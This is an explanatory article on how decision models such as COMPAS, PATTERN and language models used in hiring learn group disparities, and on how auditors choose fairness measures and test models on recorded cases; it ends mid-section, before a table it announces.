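# Testing decision models for learned prejudice and reducing it through training data, with the limits for legal decisions

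## How a model learns to treat groups differently without being told to

A decision model is a trained computer model used to make or inform decisions about people. Its output can be a score, a category, a ranking or the length of a prison term. Courts and parole boards across the United States use such models to estimate whether someone will reoffend, and banks use them to screen borrowers. Employers have begun to use language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to review job applications.

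Some of these models treat groups of people differently although nobody programmed them to. The best-known dispute is over COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Race is not among its inputs, but journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk score and then not reoffend (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe). The company behind COMPAS denied that this made the score unfair, and scholars were still arguing over the same data ten years later.

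Learned prejudice is a systematic difference in how a model treats groups. The model acquires it in training, without anyone writing it in.

### From past cases to a rule

The builders of a bail model, for example, collect records of past defendants. Each record contains features, which are facts available at the time of the decision (such as age, number of earlier arrests and neighbourhood), and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model has to predict (such as re-arrest within two years). The fitting program gives every past case a score, compares the scores with the labels (1 for re-arrest, 0 for none), and adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimise the sum of the squared differences.

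*Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, defines the ideal score as r(x) = E[Y | X = x]. The score r for a person with features x is the average label Y among all people with those features, so the ideal model is a lookup table. If police re-arrested 30 of 100 past defendants with a certain age and record, the next such defendant scores 0.30. Someone then picks a threshold, and defendants who score above it stay in jail. Real datasets don't have enough cases for every row of the table, so actual models also use data from similar rows, but the table is still a good way to understand them.

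Nothing in this procedure mentions groups. But if groups differ in their base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, and the features contain any information about group membership, the scores will differ too. "Emergent" here means only that this difference arose from training without anyone writing it in. It doesn't imply any hostility in the model. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, observes that a learning algorithm has no general way to separate knowledge (smoking is associated with cancer) from stereotype (girls like pink), because the distinction is a social judgment that can't be found in the patterns in the data.

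### The routes by which prejudice gets in

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) lists the ways a model can learn to treat groups differently, and Zuiderveen Borgesius follows that list. The simplest is learning from labels that record people's prejudiced decisions. In the 1980s, a British medical school with far more applicants than places built a program to sort them, using admission files from earlier years as examples. The people who made those earlier decisions had discriminated against women and applicants with an immigrant background, and the program did the same.

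Arrest records reflect the decisions of police, so they can be biased even though they contain no judge's or employer's opinion. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, report that Black people make up 29% of drug arrests in the United States but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. Police also arrest them for marijuana possession at about twice the white rate, although the two groups use it equally. Error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups is called label bias. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) showed that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime also varies with the offender's race, although some criminologists have regarded arrests for violence as nearly free of label bias. Nobody can say with confidence how large the bias is overall. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai find no evidence that Black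 Americans offend at a significantly higher rate, but they concede that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist, which limits their own claim as much as their opponents'.

A label can also be accurate but record the wrong thing. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If immigrants tend to live further from the city centre and so are late more often, the model will score them lower, however well they work. COMPAS has a similar problem, in addition to the biased arrests. Its makers count any new misdemeanour or felony within two years, whereas a judge deciding on bail mostly wants to know about violent crime. Arrests for violence are rare, so a model that predicted only those would have few examples to learn from, and the makers chose the broader label because it provided more. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that COMPAS is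 unbiased as a measure of re-arrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. Some targets don't have this problem, such as failure to appear for trial, because a court knows exactly who didn't turn up.

A model can also learn to treat groups differently because of who is in its sample. It fits best where it has the most cases, and a minority by definition supplies fewer. *Introduction* gives the example of a website that uses names to detect fake accounts. An unusual name is suspicious in a culture where most people share a small stock of names, while a common name is suspicious where most names are unique. A model trained mainly on the first culture will reject honest members of the second, and a seemingly good overall error rate of 5% can hide this. Over-representation also does harm. If police have stopped immigrants more often than others, their files will contain too many immigrants.

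Finally, a permitted feature can be a proxy for a protected attribute, meaning that it carries information about a characteristic, such as race or sex, for which the law restricts differences in treatment. Postcode is the standard example, because in many cities it predicts race fairly well. A proxy can also be a legitimate consideration. The number of years someone has been programming is relevant to a programming job, but it also correlates with sex because boys tend to start earlier.

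### What language models pick up from text

A language model can make decisions about people without being trained on a file of past decisions. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text (pretraining), then adjust it using chosen examples and feedback until it follows instructions (post-training). When someone then describes a job applicant or a defendant and asks for a decision, whatever the text associated with that sort of person may affect the answer.

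Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tracked how models learn stereotypes across more than 780 saved stages of training. They gave models pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and recorded which sentence each model assigned the higher probability. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers publish its intermediate stages, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply within the first 7% of pretraining and then levelled off. The preference was also stronger for pairs in which the words of the stereotyped version appeared together more often in the training text. That correlation was absent at the start and significant from step 2,000 onward, early in a run of well over a million steps. It doesn't prove causation, but it fits the obvious explanation that a model learns stereotypes the way it learns the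 rest of the language.

Two other studies support this. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the post-training data of two models and found that models had more similar cognitive biases when they shared pretraining than when they shared post-training data. The study covered about thirty biases, such as the framing effect, and only one was stereotyping. *StereoTales* (2026) found that models from different companies largely share their harmful stereotypes, probably because they share much of their training data and methods.

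In hiring, at least, language models show different prejudices from the people who wrote their training text. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had 29 models judge invented candidates for 177 occupations. Models that had been through post-training chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In field experiments with human employers, by contrast, Black applicants get 32% fewer positive responses. In the ten models they compared before and after post-training, it made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the disability penalty two and a half times as large.

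This probably doesn't contradict Yahia and colleagues, who found that post-training changed little, because preferring one sentence to another is different from picking a candidate. Before post-training, the models hardly responded to anything in the applications, including qualifications. Post-training more than tripled the weight on every qualification. Part of the growth in the effects of race and sex therefore comes from the models starting to respond to the applications, though those effects grew more than the effects of qualifications did.

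### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

The obvious remedy is to take race out of the data. A small invented example shows what happens.

Two groups, A and B, have 1,000 members each, and 20% of each group are offenders. Police catch half of the offenders in group A and a quarter of those in group B, so the data label 10% of group A and 5% of group B as offenders. The builders delete race and keep only neighbourhood as a feature. In each group, 90% live in the group's own neighbourhood and 10% in the other, and the group's offending and arrest rates are the same in both places. The lookup table now has two rows, one for each neighbourhood.

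| Neighbourhood | Residents from A | Residents from B | Recorded offenders | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 900 | 100 | 90 + 5 = 95 | 9.5% |
| B's | 100 | 900 | 10 + 45 = 55 | 5.5% |

The average risk score is 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 9.1% for group A and 5.9% for group B. Group A's average is about 1.5 times group B's, even though the groups behave identically and the model has no access to race.

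Deleting the protected attribute did reduce the gap, from 5 points to 3.2. If a share p of each group lives in its own neighbourhood, the fraction of the gap that remains is (2p − 1)², which is 64% at p = 0.9 and zero when the groups are evenly mixed. This model had only one proxy, but real data have dozens or thousands of features. *Classification* shows how features that each reveal almost nothing about a person's sex, such as a visit to a website slightly more popular with women, can together predict it accurately. Once the features jointly identify the group, a model fitted without the protected attribute is practically the same as one fitted with it.

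The problem is worse if police effort depends on the neighbourhood instead of the person. Suppose officers catch half of all offenders in A's neighbourhood and a quarter in B's, regardless of group. The recorded rates are then 9.5% for group A and 5.5% for group B. The model's average scores match these rates exactly, so deleting race from its inputs does nothing to reduce the gap. This scenario is plausible. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) cite research from Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing so.

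They also show that using neighbourhood as a feature can push a model's scores in the wrong direction. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. A model trained on arrests gives that person the higher score. They conclude that a feature should be left out if, with the other features held fixed, it correlates with the label in one direction and with actual behaviour in the other. This rule is exact for models that are linear in that feature. In their simulation, dropping neighbourhood made the model worse at predicting arrests and better at predicting crime, provided that neighbourhood itself had little influence on behaviour. No one observes actual behaviour, so anyone applying the rule has to assume how the feature correlates with it.

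Deleting all the proxies would also remove useful information, because many of them are relevant, like the years of programming. A model stripped of everything that correlates with race or sex may have little left to use. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone concludes that blocking information rarely protects anyone and that builders should alter the training data instead.

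### When a difference is a wrong

A disparity is any difference in a model's outputs between groups, such as the difference between 9.1% and 5.9% above. The model mostly did not cause that one. The police created the gap, and the model reproduced a smaller version of it in its predictions for new people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tried to separate the disparity already in the COMPAS data from the part a model adds. They found a gap in recorded reoffending of 12 to 19%, depending on the method, between Black and white people who were otherwise similar. A standard model trained on those records widened the disparity by 10.66 percentage points, and only this increase is attributable to the model. The size of each part depends on who counts as otherwise similar.

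No calculation can settle whether a disparity is wrongful. *Introduction* proposes asking whether it is justified and whether it does harm, and uses Amazon's same-day delivery as a test case. A 2016 investigation found that in many American cities, Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in an area that qualified. Amazon cited cost and efficiency. The pattern is troubling because of the history of segregation behind it; few people would have cared if the system had favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit.

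Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, usefully separate statistical bias, meaning error in the model or its data, from discriminatory bias, meaning unfair treatment of a protected group. They add that all discriminatory bias is also statistical bias. That seems too strong, because a model can predict accurately and still treat people unfairly. For example, younger defendants reoffend more often, but judges are reluctant to sentence them more harshly for it because they regard the young as less to blame.

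Auditors therefore choose a measure of unfairness before they test anything, because the common measures can conflict and an auditor who chooses afterwards can pick the most flattering one. If they then find a gap, they look for its cause, because different causes need different repairs. Adding cases from a small group will fix a thin sample, but it won't correct for a police force that catches one group's offenders twice as often. Auditors change the training data only after they have looked for the cause, and they test again once the model is in use, because its use changes the data collected later. *Introduction* recounts how Lum and Isaac ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on police records from Oakland. It would have targeted Black residents for drug policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. When they simulated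 adding the results of that policing to the records, the next round of predictions concentrated the police even more.

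## Choosing a measure of unfairness before testing

Nearly all the common measures of unfairness between groups come from four counts. A model either flags a person or doesn't, and the person later either has the outcome or doesn't. Statisticians call the table of these counts a confusion matrix.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the ProPublica story that started the COMPAS dispute, described two defendants in Broward County, Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman who had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8 out of 10 for risk. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery, whom police had picked up for shoplifting, scored 3. Two years later she had no new charges, which made her a false positive, and he was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary, which made him a false negative. A pair like this can be hand-picked, so ProPublica also counted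 the cases. The table treats a medium or high score as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, reoffended | 1,369 | 532 | 1,901 |
| Black, did not reoffend | 805 | 990 | 1,795 |
| White, reoffended | 505 | 461 | 966 |
| White, did not reoffend | 349 | 1,139 | 1,488 |

Four measures follow by division, and each matches a different person's complaint.

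| Measure | Calculation | Black | White | Who would complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | flagged ÷ everyone | 59% | 35% | Anyone who thinks the model singles out their group |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% | Someone who stayed out of trouble but got a flag |
| False negative rate | missed ÷ all who reoffended | 28% | 48% | A flagged reoffender who sees the other group's reoffenders pass as low-risk |
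| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 37% | 41% | A flagged person whose group gets less reliable flags |

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate have the same numerator, the number of defendants rated higher-risk who did not reoffend. For Black defendants, that number is 805. The false positive rate divides it by the 1,795 who did not reoffend, and the false discovery rate divides it by the 2,174 who were rated higher-risk. Black defendants do much worse than white defendants on the first measure and slightly better on the second. People often confuse the two. While defending its own story, ProPublica described the false positive rates of 45% and 23% as shares of higher-risk defendants, when they are shares of the defendants who did not reoffend.

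The flagging rate is the only one of the four measures that an auditor can calculate without knowing what happened later. That makes it popular in hiring, where auditors often apply the "four-fifths rule" (no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's). *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that this is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. The flagging rate is poorly suited to bail decisions because it doesn't measure whether the flags were right.

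Checking calibration requires the scores themselves. A score is calibrated if the people who receive it reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), a rejoinder to ProPublica, checked this for the three COMPAS risk levels. Among low-risk defendants, 29% of white and 35% of Black people reoffended. The figures were 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. The scores are therefore roughly calibrated by race, and where they aren't, they understate the Black re-arrest rate. They are much less well calibrated by sex. ProPublica found that 47.5% of high-risk women reoffended, compared with 61.2% of high-risk men, so a woman with a high score could fairly complain that it exaggerated her risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, offered a separate version for women, but Broward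 County didn't use it.

### The COMPAS dispute

For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release. They then matched these people to court records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 cases found errors in 3.75%. The final counts covered 7,214 people of all races.

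ProPublica based its accusation on the gaps in the false positive and false negative rates. Differences in criminal record didn't account for them. In a regression that controlled for age, sex, earlier offences and later reoffending, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* objected that these error rates did not account for base rates. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Northpointe preferred to compare the share of flagged defendants who reoffended. This was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a flag meant about the same thing for both groups. That share is the positive predictive value, or PPV (one minus the false discovery rate), and a model whose PPV is equal across groups has predictive parity.

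Northpointe also said ProPublica had inflated the false positives by counting medium scores as flags. ProPublica answered this well by pointing out that Northpointe had written in its own guide that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones, and that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, at 16% against 5%.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* wrongly concluded from likelihood ratios that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. The likelihood ratio is the share of reoffenders flagged divided by the share of non-reoffenders flagged, and it was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. But the chance that a flagged defendant will reoffend also depends on the group's base rate of reoffending. ProPublica's own table puts that chance at 63% for Black defendants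 and 59% for white defendants.

Flores and colleagues added that the makers of COMPAS had designed its recidivism scales for people on supervision after their cases ended, not for defendants awaiting trial. That seems right, but the criticism applies to Broward County at least as much as to ProPublica.

None of them noticed a mistake in the data. ProPublica kept a person if it had two years of follow-up or if the person had reoffended. Someone scored after 1 April 2014 could therefore enter the dataset only by reoffending, and 998 people did. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) removed them. The reoffending rate then fell from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. The false positive rates did not change, because they involve only people who did not reoffend. The false negative rates barely changed, because the 998 had much the same scores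 as other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The results on Northpointe's preferred measure look worse than before, since 45% of flagged Black defendants and 51% of flagged white defendants did not reoffend.

Other faults are harder to fix. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), note that the two-year window includes arrests made after a defendant's case had closed, which are irrelevant to release before trial. The file also has outcomes only for people whom judges did not detain. Defendants answer a COMPAS question about whether there is much crime in their neighbourhood, which people of different races may understand differently. Hundreds of researchers have still relied on this file to make choices about fairness methods, because it was public and others had used it. Bao and colleagues consider it unfit as a general benchmark, and *Algorithmic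 Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports similar advice against using it to demonstrate new methods.

All the measures that use outcomes also inherit label bias, because uncaught reoffenders count as people who did not reoffend. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, of whom 400 reoffend, and a model flags 280 of the 400 and 120 of the other 600. The true false positive rate is 20% in both groups. If police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in group A and half of those in group B, regardless of their scores, the recorded false positive rate is 27% in A and 33% in B. The more heavily policed group seems to get better treatment because fewer of its correct flags are recorded as false positives. So if police catch Black reoffenders more often than white ones, the difference in policing is unlikely to explain the gap that ProPublica found and probably hides part of it.

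*A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) goes further, arguing that because the records may be unfair, equal error rates and calibration are both inappropriate criteria for COMPAS. Any conflict between them would then be irrelevant. An auditor who doubts the label that much should look for a better label before choosing a measure.

### Why both sides could be right

The two sides mostly agreed on the numbers but disagreed over which measures of unfairness to use. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that those measures can't all be equal across groups when the groups' base rates differ.

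Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. Write TPR for the true positive rate, the share of reoffenders whom the model flags (one minus the false negative rate). The model then makes TPR × pN correct flags. A share PPV of all flags is correct, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

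FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending rates of 50% and 30%. A model works equally well for both in Northpointe's sense, because 70% of the people it flags in each group reoffend (PPV = 0.7). It also flags 70% of the reoffenders in each group (TPR = 0.7).

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (70% of them) | 350 | 210 |
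| All flags (70% are correct) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

A harmless member of the first group is 2.3 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of the second. The first group has more reoffenders, so it receives more flags, including more wrong ones, and those wrong flags are spread over fewer harmless people.

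This doesn't make the whole gap in COMPAS's false positive rates inevitable. If PPV and TPR had been the same for both races, the base rates in ProPublica's data would have made the Black false positive rate 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.9, because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about scores without a cut-off. The theorem concerns three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't reoffend. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

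To see why, let p be a group's base rate (the share of its members who reoffend), y the average score of its reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else in the group. Calibration requires the group's overall average score to equal its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). If two groups have different base rates but the same x and y, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three conditions can approximately hold only when one of the two exceptions approximately holds, so tolerating small errors doesn't remove the conflict. Handing the decision back to a judge doesn't remove it either, because the proof applies to any way of assigning risk, human or automatic.

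The theorems rule out equalizing all the measures across groups at once, but a model can still improve for every group. If PPV and TPR both rise from 0.7 to 0.9 in the example above, the false positive rates fall to 10% and 4.3%. The gap shrinks from 17 percentage points to less than 6, though the first rate is still 2.3 times the second.

Builders can also give up one equality to get another. Chouldechova calculated that equal PPVs and equal false positive rates in the COMPAS data would require a false negative rate of about 70% for Black defendants, up from 28%. Giving up exactly equal PPVs is a much smaller sacrifice. Letting them differ by even 5 percentage points makes a wide range of error rates arithmetically possible, though whether a real model can reach them depends on how informative its features are.

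### What people have argued for

Bambauer and Zarsky, in *Fair-Enough AI*, complain that policy documents on AI offer little guidance on choosing between competing versions of fairness. Scholars have offered plenty of guidance, but they disagree with one another.

Hellman (2020), a law professor, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness concerns how the judge should act. She therefore looks at errors, and compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. ProPublica counted 805 false positives and 532 false negatives for Black defendants, a ratio of 1.5, and 349 and 461 for white defendants, a ratio of 0.76. Mistakes about Black defendants were thus more often too harsh, and mistakes about white defendants more often too lenient. Barenstein's correction weakens the finding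 about white defendants. By his figures, COMPAS flagged about 32% of white defendants when 30% reoffended, and about 57% of Black defendants when 43% did. Hellman treats a difference in this ratio between groups as a reason to suspect unfairness, not proof of it. The data may be biased, or the model may be compounding an earlier injustice.

Her division between belief and action seems too neat, because judges act on what they believe. A judge who assumes that a woman rated high-risk is as dangerous as a man rated high-risk will jail some women without good reason. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that uncalibrated scores give decision-makers an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

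Hellman cites the computer scientists Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel for the view that unequal error rates mean less than they appear to. For example, suppose group A has 500 people with a 20% risk of reoffending and 500 with a 60% risk, while group B has 800 people at 20% and 200 at 60%. The risks are accurate, and a court detains everyone at 60%. The false positive rate is 33% in A and 11% in B. To equalise the rates, the court could detain 200 more people from B whose risk is only 20%, or release 333 of the 500 people in A whose risk is 60%. Either way, it would treat people with identical risks differently because of their group. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore oppose imposing any fixed parity formula, and would rather estimate risk well and weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each decision.

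This argument is strong when the risk estimates are accurate, but COMPAS estimates the risk of re-arrest, not of offending. The argument also assumes that the court has set its threshold in the right place. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and proposes measuring how automated decisions change people's welfare instead.

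Other critics want to look beyond the formulas. The impossibility results concern one decision in isolation, with the base rates and the consequences of a flag already fixed, but a government can change both. Bao and colleagues point out that many defendants miss court because of work, childcare or transport, and that text-message reminders or help with travel would address those causes. If a flag led to help with travel instead of jail, few people would mind that one group was flagged more often. This is good advice for a legislature, but an auditor testing one model still has to choose what to compare between groups.

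### Choosing by who bears the error

The auditor can start with what a flag does to a person and ask who suffers most when the flag is wrong. The main measure should use those people as its denominator.

When a flag means jail before trial or a longer sentence, it is worst for people who would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate is the measure to compare. Chouldechova showed that if every flagged defendant serves an extra year, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants who would not have reoffended is twelve months times the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, that is 2.6 months. Black reoffenders would also serve an average of 2.4 months more than white reoffenders because of the gap in false negative rates.

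When a flag brings help, such as a place in a treatment programme, the people who lose out are those who need help but are not flagged. The false negative rate is therefore the one to compare across groups, and a high false positive rate may be nearly harmless.

Choosing a measure is harder for investigations. An honest person wants to know their chance of being investigated, which is the false positive rate. But if 60% of investigations into one group find nothing, against 40% for another, officials may be investigating the first group on weaker evidence. Only the false discovery rate, the share of investigations that find nothing, shows this difference. Amsterdam had to choose a measure of this kind for a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Where a judge sees the score and makes the decision, the test should also check calibration, because a judge can't sensibly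 use a score whose meaning changes with the defendant's race or sex.

The public cost of mistakes also matters. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs between 2.6 and 15 times as much as a false alarm. Such a ratio helps to decide where to put the cut-off, but it doesn't determine how the resulting errors should be divided between groups.

Comparing groups can also miss a problem that affects everyone. *Algorithmic Fairness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers such non-comparative complaints. A model that wrongly flagged 45% of harmless people of every race would have equal false positive rates, but it would still be a poor basis for jailing anyone. The auditor should therefore set a maximum for the error rate as well as for the gap between groups.

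The auditor should put all of this in writing, including the cut-off and the largest acceptable gap, before anyone sees the results, and should then publish all four counts for every group. ProPublica published its counts, so Chouldechova and Barenstein could calculate measures that its reporters had not chosen.

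## Testing a model on recorded cases

The basic test of a trained model is to run it on old cases with known outcomes and count its mistakes in each group. The cases must be held out, meaning the builders didn't use them in training. A model fits the quirks of its training cases, so its error rates on those cases are lower than they will be for new people.

PATTERN, the risk score used in US federal prisons, is a good example because the government publishes the counts. Congress required such a score in the First Step Act of 2018. PATTERN adds up points for facts such as age, criminal history and courses completed in prison, but not race, and sorts prisoners into minimum, low, medium and high risk. Men and women have separate versions, each with one scale for any new arrest and another for violence. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days they take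 part in programmes, or 15 days if both scales keep rating them minimum or low. Prisoners rated medium or high must also petition the warden before they can use their credits, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by Congress's audit office, GAO. Wrongly rating a harmless person medium or high can therefore keep them in prison longer, so the false positive rate is the natural main measure.

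The latest test, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), checked whether 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019 were arrested again or returned to federal prison within three years. PATTERN came into use only in January 2020, so the review calculated their scores afterwards from old files. That was an advantage, because the scores could not have affected when these people got out.

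### Finding out who belongs to which group

Prisons record race, but many banks and employers don't. The best source of data on race is people's own answers, which are often missing. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) had no recorded race for about 60% of the job applicants it studied, and left them out of its racial comparisons.

An auditor who has names and addresses can estimate race instead. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans live in a certain neighbourhood but only 1 in every 10,000 white Americans do. For someone with that surname and address, the odds of being Black rather than white are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, so the probability of being Black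 is about 67%.

Wrong guesses about which group people belong to usually make a gap look smaller. If 80% of the people the auditor assigns to group A belong to group A, and 20% of those assigned to group B also belong to group A, a true gap of 20 percentage points is measured as (0.8 − 0.2) × 20 = 12 percentage points. This assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's flags, which is doubtful. The method identifies Black people most easily in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where police may also make more arrests, so the measured gap can be too large. Asking a sample of people which group they belong to is a worthwhile check on the guesses.

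### Error rates and their margins

PATTERN shows why the auditor has to fix the cut-off in advance. If only a high rating counts as a flag, the false positive rates on the general scale are 15% for Black men and 6% for white men, a gap of 8 points. If a medium rating counts too, the gap is almost 22 points. The second cut-off is the right one because prisoners rated medium or high lose the extra credit.

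The table applies it to men on the general scale, using the National Institute of Justice's published counts. "Harmless" here means only that the records show no new arrest or return to prison.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless men | 6,175 | 7,373 | 4,339 | 392 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,172 | 2,994 | 1,017 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 19.0% | 40.6% | 23.4% | 40.8% |
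| Gap from white men, in points | | 21.6 | 4.5 | 21.8 |
| 95% confidence interval | | 20.1 to 23.1 | 2.9 to 6.1 | 16.9 to 26.8 |

A confidence interval gives the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well. If two groups of m and n harmless people have false positive rates a and b, the interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/m + b(1 − b)/n). The gaps for Black and Native American men are nearly the same, but the interval for Native American men is more than three times as wide because it is based on only 392 people.

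The false discovery rate is also higher for Black men. Of the Black men flagged, 34% stayed out of trouble, compared with 28% of the white men flagged. Both measures are therefore worse for Black men, unlike in the COMPAS data.

The National Institute of Justice gives most weight to calibration. Its researchers fitted a regression that predicts re-arrest from the PATTERN score and race together. If race still improves the prediction when the score is included, people with the same score have different re-arrest rates depending on their race. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to be re-arrested than white men with the same score, and Black women 7.9 points less likely than white women. The score therefore overstates Black people's risk relative to white people's, and both differences had grown since the previous year's test. The violence scale for men understates Black men's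 relative risk, since they were 4.9 points more likely to be re-arrested for a violent crime than white men with the same score.

PATTERN's general score understates the risk that Native American men will reoffend, even though their false positive rate is high. Their reoffending rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than that of white men with the same score. Overall, 72% of them reoffended, as did 53% of those rated minimum or low risk. An auditor would conclude that PATTERN is too harsh on them from false positives alone, but too lenient from calibration alone.

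The headline accuracy figure shows none of this. If one man who reoffended and one who didn't are picked at random, the chance that PATTERN gives the first a higher score is about 78%, which counts as strong prediction in this field. The chance is 80% among white men and 75% among Black men. The National Institute of Justice calls the racial differences its leading concern about PATTERN, but it doesn't specify how large a gap would make the tool fail. The First Step Act calls only for disparities to be reduced as far as possible. Without a limit fixed in advance, a gap can grow from one year to the next and the tool can still be found valid in each test.

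The published error rates also treat each scale separately, although a prisoner needs a low rating on both to earn the extra credit. The two scales give 11% of men different ratings. A test of the actual decision would combine the two ratings, then count the errors by race.

### How many cases a test needs

Auditors should work out the sample size before they start, because a test with too few cases will probably find nothing even if the model is unfair. Suppose the true false positive rates are 20% in one group and 25% in the other. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. With equal groups, the number of harmless people needed in each is

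n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Only people without the outcome count towards a false positive rate, so if half of a group reoffends, the auditor needs 2,180 of its members. If that group makes up 10% of the cases, the file must hold about 21,800.

This estimate is a little pessimistic, because a file of that size would contain nine times as many people from the larger group, and their error rate would be known almost exactly. About 640 harmless people from the smaller group would be enough, or about 12,900 cases in all. The number needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. Telling an error rate of 20% from one of 22.5% takes about 4,200 harmless people in each of two equal groups.

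Many real groups are far smaller. The PATTERN file has 96 Asian women, and the violence scale's false negative rate for them is 100%, but only one of them had a violent re-arrest. The National Institute of Justice sensibly marks every result where any of the four counts is below 30. An auditor with a small group can pool several years of cases or report the wide interval, but shouldn't conclude that there is no gap just because the test didn't find one.

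### Disparities that totals hide

A gap between two large groups can be much wider in some subgroups than in others. With men and women pooled, PATTERN's general scales wrongly flag 37.6% of Black people who did not reoffend and 17.5% of white people who did not reoffend, a gap of 20 points. Nearly all of this gap comes from men. Among women the rates are 13.1% and 11.2%, and the interval for the gap runs from −0.8 to 4.7 points, so there may be no gap. But 46% of the Black women the scales flagged did not reoffend, compared with 37% of the white women they flagged.

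A model can pass separate tests for race and sex and still treat some combinations of the two badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) named this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. The invented case below has 100 harmless people in each cell.

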